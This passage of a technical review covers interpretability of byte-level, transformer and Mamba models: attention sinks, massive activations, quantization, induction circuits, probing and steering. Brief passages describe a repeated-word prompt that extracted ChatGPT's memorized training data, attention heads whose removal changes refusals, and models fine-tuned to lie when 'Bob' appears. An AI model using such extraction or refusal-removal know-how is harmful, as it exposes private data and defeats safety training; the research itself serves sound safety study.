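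Comparing prompts also becomes harder. To find out which activations matter, researchers often copy them from one prompt into another. "The boy near the car" and "The boys near the car" both have five tokens, so each activation has a counterpart. As bytes they have 20 and 21, and everything after "boy" shifts by one position. With learned patch boundaries, even the number of patches may differ. Another common method multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each possible next token. In a byte-level model the scores are for single bytes, and a high score for "g" fits "greet" and "go" equally well.

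Linear probes and steering need only activation vectors, so researchers can refit them for models that work on bytes or patches. Models converted from subword tokens to bytes would be a good test of how well existing probes carry over. Bolmo's trunk started as Olmo 3 7B, so a researcher could fit a probe on Olmo 3, apply it to Bolmo's trunk and measure how much accuracy it keeps. If accuracy dropped, refitting the probe on Bolmo would show whether the old probe no longer fit or the property was no longer linearly readable.

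### Safety tests and adoption

Apparently nobody has published a test of whether safety training works as well in byte-level models as in tokenized ones, or whether probes for harmful requests work in byte-level models. Interpretability research on byte-level transformers is mostly about how they segment text. Older work by Radford and colleagues on a recurrent network went further because it included steering. Suitable models for safety tests now exist. Aleph Alpha's releases include a version with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers and is a common way to train refusals.

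No leading model is known to read raw bytes, though a closed laboratory could be using them without outsiders knowing. Raschka lists no byte-level model among the releases of 2026, and even Aleph Alpha's model from October has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries. *EvaByte* reports that an open byte-level model, which the university research group HKU NLP trained on 1.5 trillion bytes, matches modern tokenized models. Pagnoni and colleagues note a practical obstacle, which is that existing software libraries suit tokenized transformers, so BLT may run more slowly than its operation count suggests.

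## Attention sinks and massive activations

Because softmax weights sum to one, an attention head must assign its full weight to some tokens even when none is relevant. In most transformers, much of this weight goes to the first token, even when that token has little to do with the text. Xiao and colleagues called such a token an attention sink in 2023. The same token usually also has massive activations, which are values in a few channels of its residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than normal.

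### Why a head needs a sink

A head that helps verbs agree with their subjects isn't needed at most positions. Suppose it can attend to ten tokens, none of them relevant. If all ten scores are 0, each token gets 10% of the weight, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant values to the residual stream. Now suppose the first token scores 5 while the other nine stay at 0. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$, the first token gets $148.4 / (148.4 + 9)$, or about 94%, and each of the others gets 0.6%. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Even with this sink, if one of the other nine tokens is relevant and scores 9, it gets 98% of the weight.

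Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key and value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, however, so it still gets high attention scores. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. By that standard, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% of those in GPT-2 XL have a sink. With random tokens as input, the share in Llama 3 8B was still 91%. In a small model they trained, sinks appeared after one to two thousand steps of pretraining. Post-training made little difference to sinks in most of the models they compared.

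*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers tasks in which a model must respond to a trigger and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that a softmax model can perform well on these tasks only with a strong sink at every position without the trigger. Small models trained on such a task behaved as predicted. A model with ReLU attention, which does not force the attention weights to sum to one, was about as accurate but gave the first token almost no weight.

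### How an early layer creates the sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the second feed-forward layer produces them. They then stay in the residual stream through most of the network, because later layers only add to the stream and their additions are much smaller. Near the end, another feed-forward layer cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

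The gated feed-forward layer in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. For the tokens in question, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing. In a few neurons the two linear functions also read nearly the same direction $s$, so the layer adds approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

to each affected channel. Here $\tilde{x}$ is the normalized input, $s$ has length one, and $\lambda$ is a large constant for that channel. In Llama 2 7B, $\tilde{x}$ has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 64. If it points in a random direction, the squared term is about 1, but if it points along $s$, the term is 4,096. Only tokens close to this direction therefore get massive activations.

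The first token reaches this direction reliably because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always one, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to its normalized vector in every text. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary entry of seven models in the first position, and at least 98% of the entries produced massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, much like those of glitch tokens. Periods and newlines can also become sinks because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

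Normalization then makes these tokens nearly identical. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates in which one channel is 2,000, another is 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size. Its root mean square is about 35, so normalization reduces the two large channels to about 57 and 29 and the others to about 0.03, which leaves almost nothing of the token's own meaning. Since the large channels keep nearly the same ratio in every text, the token's key is nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that point toward it.

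The order in which massive activations and the sink appear fits this account. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B disappeared when one channel of the first token was set to a strongly negative value just before the early feed-forward layer. The first token's share of attention in the next block fell from about 89% to 46%, so massive activations support much of the sink in this model, but not all of it.

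### What happens when the attention rule changes

Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each attention weight separately, so all the weights can be close to zero. In models with about 60 million parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, the share rose to 30.2%. The sink therefore depends on the fixed total rather than on the shape of the softmax function. In a model with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without rescaling reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and removed the massive activations. Its loss on new text was slightly worse, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

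Developers can also keep softmax and give it an artificial sink. Gu and colleagues added a learned key to each head, with its value fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then used this key as their sink, and none used the first token. When they replaced the zero value with fixed vectors of increasing norm, heads went back to using the first token. A sink must therefore take up attention weight while adding almost nothing to the head's output.

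OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a simpler version, a learned number $b$ for each head that appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

$$\tilde{a}_{s} = \frac{\exp(z_s)}{\exp(b) + \sum_r \exp(z_r)}$$

Here $z_s$ is the score of token $s$. If $b = 5$ and nine tokens have scores of 0, the nine tokens together get 5.7% of the weight, and the rest goes to no token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as computing ordinary softmax attention and multiplying the result by $\sigma(\log \sum_r \exp(z_r) - b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. In the example, the multiplier is $\sigma(\log 9 - 5) \approx 0.057$. A learned sink term is therefore a gate that reduces a head's output when none of its scores is high.

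In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the gate its own weights. For each token, the model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the token's normalized vector and multiplies each head's output by them. They compared more than 30 variants, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and ordinary models with 1.7 billion, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The table gives results for the larger models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

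| Gate | First token's share of attention | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On head outputs, from 0 to 1 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On head outputs, from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |
| On values, from 0 to 1 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

The gate in the third row cannot go below 0.5, so it cannot switch a head off, and the sink in that model was almost as strong as without a gate. Sinks seem to form because the model has no other way to switch heads off. When Qiu and colleagues extended smaller models to texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. Alibaba adopted the output gate in Qwen3-Next.

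Developers can train good models without sinks, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing the sink from a finished model always worsened performance, while moderately weakening it improved results.

### Whether sinks and massive activations need each other

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time.

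| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function on each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Output gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

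The second and third rows show sinks without very large activations, and the last row shows a model with few sinks but the largest activations. None of these changes made perplexity worse. Sun and colleagues therefore call the co-occurrence of sinks and massive activations "largely an architectural artifact" of how transformers apply normalization. They also conclude from the last row that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text by letting them ignore the rest.

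*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that both phenomena limit how much attention mixes information between tokens, because too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors too similar. Sinks would limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations would limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. Suppressing the massive activations in a trained model can weaken the sink, but deleting the sink token's value vector then restores the sink. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that artificial keys attracted attention weight only while their values were small. If the proposal is right, massive activations are one way of making a sink harmless, and a model with another way would not need them.

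The two accounts are largely compatible, since a mechanism can be useful in one architecture and unnecessary in another, but they differ more on gates. According to the ICML work, gates remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. This is fairly accurate for the value gate of Qiu and colleagues, but their output gate also removed most of the sink, as did the output gate that Sun and colleagues tested.

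Neither account explains why training produces such large values. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) propose that attention sinks lead to them. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token an attention weight of 0.9, its value vector receives gradients from all 1,000. Normalization shrinks a gradient in proportion to the size of the vector it normalizes, so a very large activation at the first token weakens these gradients. To test this, they multiplied each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v \rVert^2 / (\lVert v \rVert^2 + C)$, where $C$ is a positive constant. This hardly changes long vectors, but it strongly shrinks short ones, such as the sink's, and the gradients that pass through them. With this change, models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters kept their sinks and had smaller activations.

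The result supports their explanation, but it doesn't rule out the ICML one, because the change also makes the sink's value smaller when the model reads text. Causation may also run both ways, with sinks pushing a model toward massive activations during training and those activations then helping to produce the sinks in the finished model.

### Outlier channels and the optimizer

Massive activations occur at a few tokens, whereas an outlier channel is large for most tokens. The choice of optimizer seems to affect outlier channels, since Adam scales each weight's update separately, which can favour particular channels, and Muon's updates should not favour any.

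Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested this on models with 1.4 billion parameters. They measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a few values are far bigger than the rest. After 100 billion training tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with the usual arrangement of Muon on most weights and Adam on the embeddings, and 361 with Muon on all weights. Switching to Muon in the usual arrangement therefore does not remove the outliers, and DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which use a similar arrangement, may still have outlier channels.

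Park and colleagues brought the figure down to 0.04 with two further changes. They gave normalization one learned scale for the whole vector instead of one per channel, and they added a learned matrix next to each embedding table to spread large values over many channels. A model trained this way on 1 trillion tokens still had no outliers, though it did have attention sinks, and training took 2% longer. So outliers result from how developers train a model, but sinks will remain as long as softmax gives attention heads nowhere else to put attention they don't need.

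The choice of optimizer seems to affect activation outliers much less after pretraining than during it. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for distillation and fine-tuning and found only small differences.

### Compression, repeated words and attention maps

Developers often compress models through quantization, which stores their numbers with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit method rounds each value in a vector to one of 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 to 7 steps, and the largest value sets the step size. If the largest value is 3.5, the step is 0.5, and 1.2 becomes 1.0. If it is a massive activation of 700, the step is 100, and every value between −50 and 50 becomes 0. Newer methods first rotate the vectors to spread large values out, but according to *OffQ* (2026), 4-bit compression of weights, activations and cache remains unreliable.

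Park and colleagues' model without outliers averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks after 4-bit compression, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. But small outliers do not guarantee a good result. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and compressed the versions that had reached the same loss. Muon gave the smallest outliers, yet its 760-million-parameter model scored 50.0% after compression, compared with 59.2% for AdamW, a standard form of Adam, and 59.3% for Shampoo, which gave the largest outliers. Vlassis and colleagues explain that a measure of outliers in one layer does not capture how rounding errors build up across the network.

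A compressed model may therefore behave differently from the one a laboratory tested for safety. Both studies measured general ability, so they do not show whether refusals or probes suffer more than other behaviour. Developers can find out by repeating their safety tests on the compressed version.

When users ask a chat model to repeat one word many times, it sometimes drifts into unrelated text. In 2023, researchers used such a prompt to make ChatGPT print memorized training data, and in 2025 Yona and colleagues traced failures on repeated words to attention sinks. Gu and colleagues explain part of the mechanism. If a text consists of one repeated token, all the values that a head averages are the same, so the result is the same whatever the weights. In models with rotary position embeddings, position affects only the weights, so every token gets the same vector as the first one, including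 its massive activations, and attention spreads out over all of them. On this input, the share of heads with a sink fell to zero in Mistral 7B and two Llama models. It was still 62% in GPT-2 XL, which adds position information directly to the embeddings.

A real prompt has other words before the repeated word, so the repeated tokens would only approach this state. Models with output gates or learned sink terms depend less on the first token and might avoid this failure, but Gu and colleagues did not test that.

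A more common problem is reading attention maps as explanations of what a model used. Suppose a head at "car" in "The boys near the car" gives 94% of its weight to "The" and 5% to "boys". If the value of "The" has length 0.02 and that of "boys" has length 1, their contributions have lengths of about 0.02 and 0.05, so "boys" contributes more despite its much smaller weight. Removing sinks does not make the maps reliable, since a gated head can give "boys" 90% of its weight and then have its output multiplied by almost zero. Using attention as evidence therefore requires including the values and the gate, and checking the result by ablation.

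### Counterparts in recurrent and hybrid models

Mamba has no softmax, so its layers don't have to distribute a fixed total of attention across tokens. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, nevertheless describe a "state sink" in Mamba and Mamba-2. The step size $\Delta_t$, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the state, is unusually large at newlines and at the marker that begins a text. A large step could clear old information from the state at these boundaries. Jiang and Zhang consider this mechanism distinct from that of an attention sink.

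They then tested whether the heads with this response are the ones that matter. In Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, about 5% of heads responded specifically to the marker that begins a text. Silencing them made predictions just after the marker much worse, but silencing another set of heads, which shared only 13 of 254 with the first, did at least as much damage. The step size itself mattered little. Changing it in the selected heads raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 1.2. Silencing the same heads' outputs raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, a factor of at least 4.5. Heads with a large step size are important, but the step size does not seem to be the reason.

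The choice of measure also affects which units count as part of the state sink. Jiang and Zhang had predicted that at least three of four other measures would largely agree with theirs, but the overlap was only slightly above chance.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) examines the first token's influence in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. A Mamba layer's output at one token is a sum of contributions from all earlier tokens, each reduced by the decay since then, so researchers can calculate a weight for every pair of tokens as if the layer used attention. The first token had the highest average weight, which rose with depth. A strong influence of the first token is therefore not unique to softmax, and the explanation that softmax weights must sum to a fixed total does not apply to Mamba.

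Hybrids have softmax in their attention layers and can have both sinks and massive activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two coincide less reliably in hybrids. Compared with a full-attention model, the sink token's activations rank lower in size, and the token with the largest activation changes more often between layers. A tool that finds sinks by looking for the largest activation could therefore pick the wrong token in a hybrid. The study instead identifies sinks by how much attention each token receives in the full-attention layers.

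## Attention-head circuits and their counterparts in recurrent models

A circuit is a group of components that together perform one identifiable step of a model's computation. The best-known circuit in transformers is the induction head, which continues repeated text. It consists of two attention heads in different layers, so it is a good test of what remains when recurrent layers replace most of the attention layers.

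### How an induction head continues a repeated pair

Suppose a model has to predict the next word of a text that begins "Maria Rossi called. Later Maria". "Rossi" is a good guess even if the name never occurred in training, because "Rossi" followed "Maria" earlier in the text.

The first head, in an early layer, attends from each token to the token immediately before it. At "Rossi" it copies information about "Maria" into the residual stream, so the vector there also records the preceding word. In a later layer, the second head computes a query at the second "Maria" that matches any key recording "Maria" as the preceding word. Only "Rossi" has such a key. If that match scores 6 and the other five tokens score 0, "Rossi" gets about 99% of the attention. The head then copies the identity of "Rossi" to the final position, which raises the score of "Rossi" as the next word.

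A single attention layer could not do this, because in the first layer the key at "Rossi" depends only on "Rossi" and has nothing in common with "Maria". The first head has to change the key that the second head uses, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls K-composition.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) observed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as models become much better at in-context learning (using information in the prompt). Barez and colleagues explain that disabling these heads in small models with only attention layers shows that in-context learning depends on them. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

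### Why safety researchers look for circuits

A probe can show that a model represents a request as harmful. A circuit would also show which components turn that representation into a refusal, and therefore which changes to the model might prevent the refusal. In-context learning also matters for safety because it lets a prompt change a model's behaviour without any training that developers could inspect. Olsson and colleagues begin their paper by discussing the safety problems that transformers pose as they become more widespread.

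Researchers later looked for the heads behind safety behaviour itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that this behaviour depends on a small subset of heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal. Disabling 3% of these heads reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. Disabling heads is a limited repair, because disabling many can ruin the model's writing and other components can partly compensate for the disabled heads.

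Such searches cover only attention heads, so in a hybrid they would miss the recurrent layers.

### The same task in Mamba

Mamba can also continue repeated pairs. Before the recurrent update, each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, which combines a token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, using fixed learned weights. The convolution can perform the same function as the first head without a separate layer.

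In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced the process in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from an altered text and measured how far the correct word's score fell. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. In the example, that layer's convolution would combine "Maria" and "Rossi". The layer would write the pair into its state one token later, at "called", and read "Rossi" back at the second "Maria". Wang and colleagues could not explain this delay, which the transformer circuit does not have, but they still conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm.

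*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) shows how a state can serve as a lookup table. If nothing decays, the layer's output at token $t$ is

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \hat{x}_\tau\,(B_\tau \cdot C_t)$$

where $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the content the layer wrote at token $\tau$, $B_\tau$ is the write vector and $C_t$ is the vector it reads with. Suppose these vectors have length one and different words have write vectors nearly at right angles. The dot product is then close to 1 for a matching word and close to 0 for the rest, so the sum returns roughly what the layer wrote at the match. The write vector acts as a key and the read vector as a query.

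In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models of several architectures on sequences like "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", but with 32 pairs. The correct continuation here is 3, because 3 followed the earlier C. They changed the first occurrence of the queried letter, so that the model could no longer look up the answer, and then restored a single token's original activation at the input to the second layer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer in the largest models.

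| Architecture | Original sequence | Letter changed | Restored at the letter's number | Restored at the final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the attention model, the first layer attaches each letter to its number and the second layer looks up the answer, as in an induction head. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer already brings the answer to the final letter. Inside Mamba's first layer, the convolution usually carried the letter one token past its number, the same delay Wang and colleagues saw in a model trained on ordinary text. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn the task.

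The result changed when the distance between related symbols could vary, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". On an artificial version of this task, Mamba learned the task without the convolution, and in that case it spread the computation over two layers, much as attention models do. The solution a model learns therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

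### What the recurrent layers do in a hybrid

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Mamba-2-based Granite 4.0 hybrids. They found that the work was not simply divided between a few attention layers that do all the looking up and recurrent layers that only summarize. Their prompts listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key.

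When Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B short after each layer in turn, the correct value from the prompt's list first became readable at the fifth of the model's eight attention layers. The three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determine which entry that attention layer reads. The researchers took the output of these three layers at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into another prompt with the same list but a different question. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the recurrent state worked equally well, and copying the output of any other block of recurrent layers had no effect.

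Deleting the same block gave a less clear result. The attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In Qwen3.5-27B, Zeng and colleagues had to replace several blocks at once to redirect the answer, because no single block was enough. Someone who studied only the attention heads of these models would find where the lookup happens but miss how the model selects what to look up.

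### How facts travel through Mamba

Repeated pairs are a narrow task. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model can complete correctly only by using what it learned in training. They set Mamba's attention-like weights between chosen tokens to zero, as researchers do with attention weights in transformers. They did this across nine consecutive layers at a time, using 672 facts that all the models knew.

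In every model, blocking the route from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers made the answer much less likely. In Mamba, information about the subject travels mainly through slowly decaying parts of the state. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the channels had about as much effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost none.

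Other routes differed between GPT-2 and the Mamba models. GPT-2 relied on the relation words ("is owned by") in its early layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later ones. Blocking the first token hurt GPT-2's performance but had little effect on the Mamba models, even Falcon-Mamba-7B, where that token has a high average weight. In the original Mamba, blocking the last token's contribution to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, which Endy and colleagues report they cannot explain.

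### General methods on recurrent models

Steering and probing do not require attention heads. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) applied three such methods to two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. Some tests compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data.

The steering experiments used difference-of-averages directions for seven behaviours. The largest change in probability was about 15 percentage points in Mamba (for survival instinct) and about 20 in BTLM (for hallucination). Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in these two models. The effects were smaller but more consistent in RWKV 7B than in Llama 2 7B.

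Paulo and colleagues expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, but the effects were not larger. The state did give them a second place to intervene. They steered the residual stream at every token the model wrote, whereas a single addition to the recurrent state just before the answer was enough to make RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects were not additive.

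The second method, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Applying the unembedding matrix directly to the vector $x_l$, a method called the logit lens, often works badly in early layers, which may represent information in a different form. The tuned lens first translates the vector:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\big)$$

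Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and researchers train $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the prediction at each layer resembles the model's final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at each layer, and its predictions improved with depth. The tuned lens depends on each layer adding its output to a running vector, as layers do in all three designs.

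The third test is the closest to a safety application. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions falsely if the prompt contained the name "Bob" and truthfully if it contained "Alice". They fitted probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested whether the probes could identify the right answer on hard "Bob" questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a simple difference-of-averages probe scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer. A detector for flagging "Bob" prompts as unusual did slightly worse in Mamba, at 0.82 against 0.85. Probes can thus recover the correct answer when a recurrent model outputs a false one, at least if the falsehood comes from this kind of fine-tuning.

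Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) developed a method specifically for the Mamba family in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They looked for a layer that restricts the flow of information, then for units in that layer whose activations vary strongly with the step size of the recurrent update. In layer 20 of Mamba-130M, they multiplied the activations of 435 of the 768 units by five and those of another 155 by two. Across seven models and six benchmarks, such changes raised scores by an average of 8.27%, with settings tuned only on general text.

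The gain is weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it seems. The intervention amplifies more than three quarters of the layer's units, and two of the seven models are the team's own modified versions of Mamba. The figures also conflict. The paper reports a 17.5% improvement for Mamba on an instruction-following test, but elsewhere lists 72.5% accuracy for both the steered and original models. The benchmarks measure ability, so they do not show whether the method can change safety behaviour.

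### What deleting one direction can show

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether deleting a probe's direction can show that a model uses the information the probe reads. The study fine-tuned Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M to track, in separate tasks, whether a sequence had contained an odd number of ones so far, how many brackets were open, and the order of three items as they were rearranged.

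In Mamba, deleting a single probe direction had no clear effect on the odd-or-even task or on rearrangements, whichever layer Jiang chose. On brackets, however, deleting the direction at layer 19 lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while deleting it at layer 23, where the probe read the count best, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Jiang also tested patching by running the model on an altered sequence and replacing the activation at the answer position with the one from the original sequence. At the second-to-last layer, this recovered 97.5% of the lost difference in the correct answer's score on the odd-or-even task and 98.4% on brackets. The activation there therefore nearly determines the answer, even where deleting one direction from it changes nothing. The result does not show where the computation happens, because only one layer follows.

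This is probably because the activation holds the quantity more than once. If a model stores a value $y$ as $(y, y)$ and a probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second coordinate. In a small four-layer Mamba, a probe scored 98.7% on the odd-or-even task before the deletion, and a probe refitted afterward scored 98.8%.

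Jiang repeatedly fitted and deleted directions, up to 256 of the 768 dimensions. On the odd-or-even task, this reduced above-chance accuracy by 89% in Mamba-130M and 71% in Pythia, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by 1–2%. The problem is therefore with the single-direction test, and it affects both architectures. A researcher who deletes a "harmful request" direction and sees no change should refit the probe before concluding that the model does not use information about harmfulness.

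Moving tools to Mamba can also make them read the wrong activations without any error message. A Mamba block returns its new output and the previous residual stream separately, so code that saves only the residual stream reads it one block too early.

### Which findings belong to the task

To continue a repeated pair, any model has to link two words, keep the link, and find it again from the first word alone, so it is unsurprising that very different networks do all this. Swapping parts between models gives stronger evidence of similarity. Zeng and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers that select the entry in Granite 4.0 1B with those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, adding only linear maps between the two models' activations. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when nothing replaced the original layers and 28% when the recurrent part of the inserted layers was switched off. The swap also worked in the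 other direction. A similar swap from Granite 4.0 7B to Qwen3.5-9B largely failed, perhaps because the larger Granite model divides the work between two blocks.

The task probably also requires information to move from a fact's subject to the last token, since a model that writes from left to right makes its prediction there. The pair of heads in successive layers is a solution specific to attention, as the convolution is to Mamba. Removing the convolution lowered small Mamba models' scores by 12.6 percentage points on Jiang's rearrangement task and 6.8 on the odd-or-even task, but made no significant difference on the brackets task.

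Counterparts to safety-relevant heads are harder to locate. Any chat model that refuses harmful requests must get from recognizing harm to declining, but it need not use a few attention heads to do this. In a hybrid model, researchers could repeat the search in the remaining attention layers and might find heads whose removal changes refusals. If refusal works like the lookup in Qwen3.5, the recurrent layers before those heads would determine what they read, so researchers would also have to swap recurrent states between harmful and harmless prompts.

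## Features as directions in the residual stream

Attention heads and recurrent layers both write their results into the residual stream. Most tools that safety researchers use on the stream, including probes and steering, assume that a property such as "plural subject" or "harmful request" corresponds to a direction in it. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that its meaning varied between papers.

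### Reading, changing and storing a property

People use the phrase for at least three claims about an activation $x$ and a property with value $z$:

- Reading: a linear probe can recover the property, so that $w \cdot x + b \approx z$ for some vector $w$ and offset $b$.
- Changing: adding a fixed vector $v$ to $x$ makes the model behave as if $z$ had changed.
- Storing: the activation is a sum $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$, in which each property $i$ contributes its value $z_i$ times a fixed vector $a_i$.

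The direction that stores a feature can differ from the probe direction that reads it. Suppose a two-dimensional activation stores plural along $(1, 0)$ and formality along $(0.6, 0.8)$. These directions are not at right angles, so a probe for plural has to cancel the influence of formality. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ does this because its dot product is 1 with the plural direction and 0 with the formality direction. The matching probe for formality is $(0, 1.25)$. Steering by adding $(1, 0)$ raises the plural score by 1 and leaves the formality score unchanged. Adding the probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ instead raises the plural score by 1.56 and lowers the formality score by 0.94, so the text would also become more casual.

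Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat reading and storing as separate hypotheses for this reason. The example also fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for a probe is usually not the best one for steering. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that probe and steering vectors transform differently when the coordinates change. If every activation $x$ becomes $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe vector $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same scores. The two transformations are the same only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection.

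Researchers also disagree about how many properties the hypothesis covers. In the strong version, models represent all features as directions, and in the weak version, they represent some this way. A counterexample can refute the strong version, but nothing can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, property and dataset for every claim, and whether the model uses the information or merely contains it.

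Whether a linear probe can read a property from a model's activations can depend on exactly how the property is defined. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%.

There is evidence that information about whether a verb is singular or plural can be both read from a model's activations and changed there. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that deleting a linear subspace removed most of the information about verb number. It also reports that, for at least one concept in two language models, changing the activation inside such a subspace controlled which form of a word the model produced.

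### Fitting more features than dimensions

In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. A language model probably needs to distinguish far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so with directions that are only nearly at right angles.

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between two random unit vectors in that space averages zero, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, and fewer than 100 of them would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

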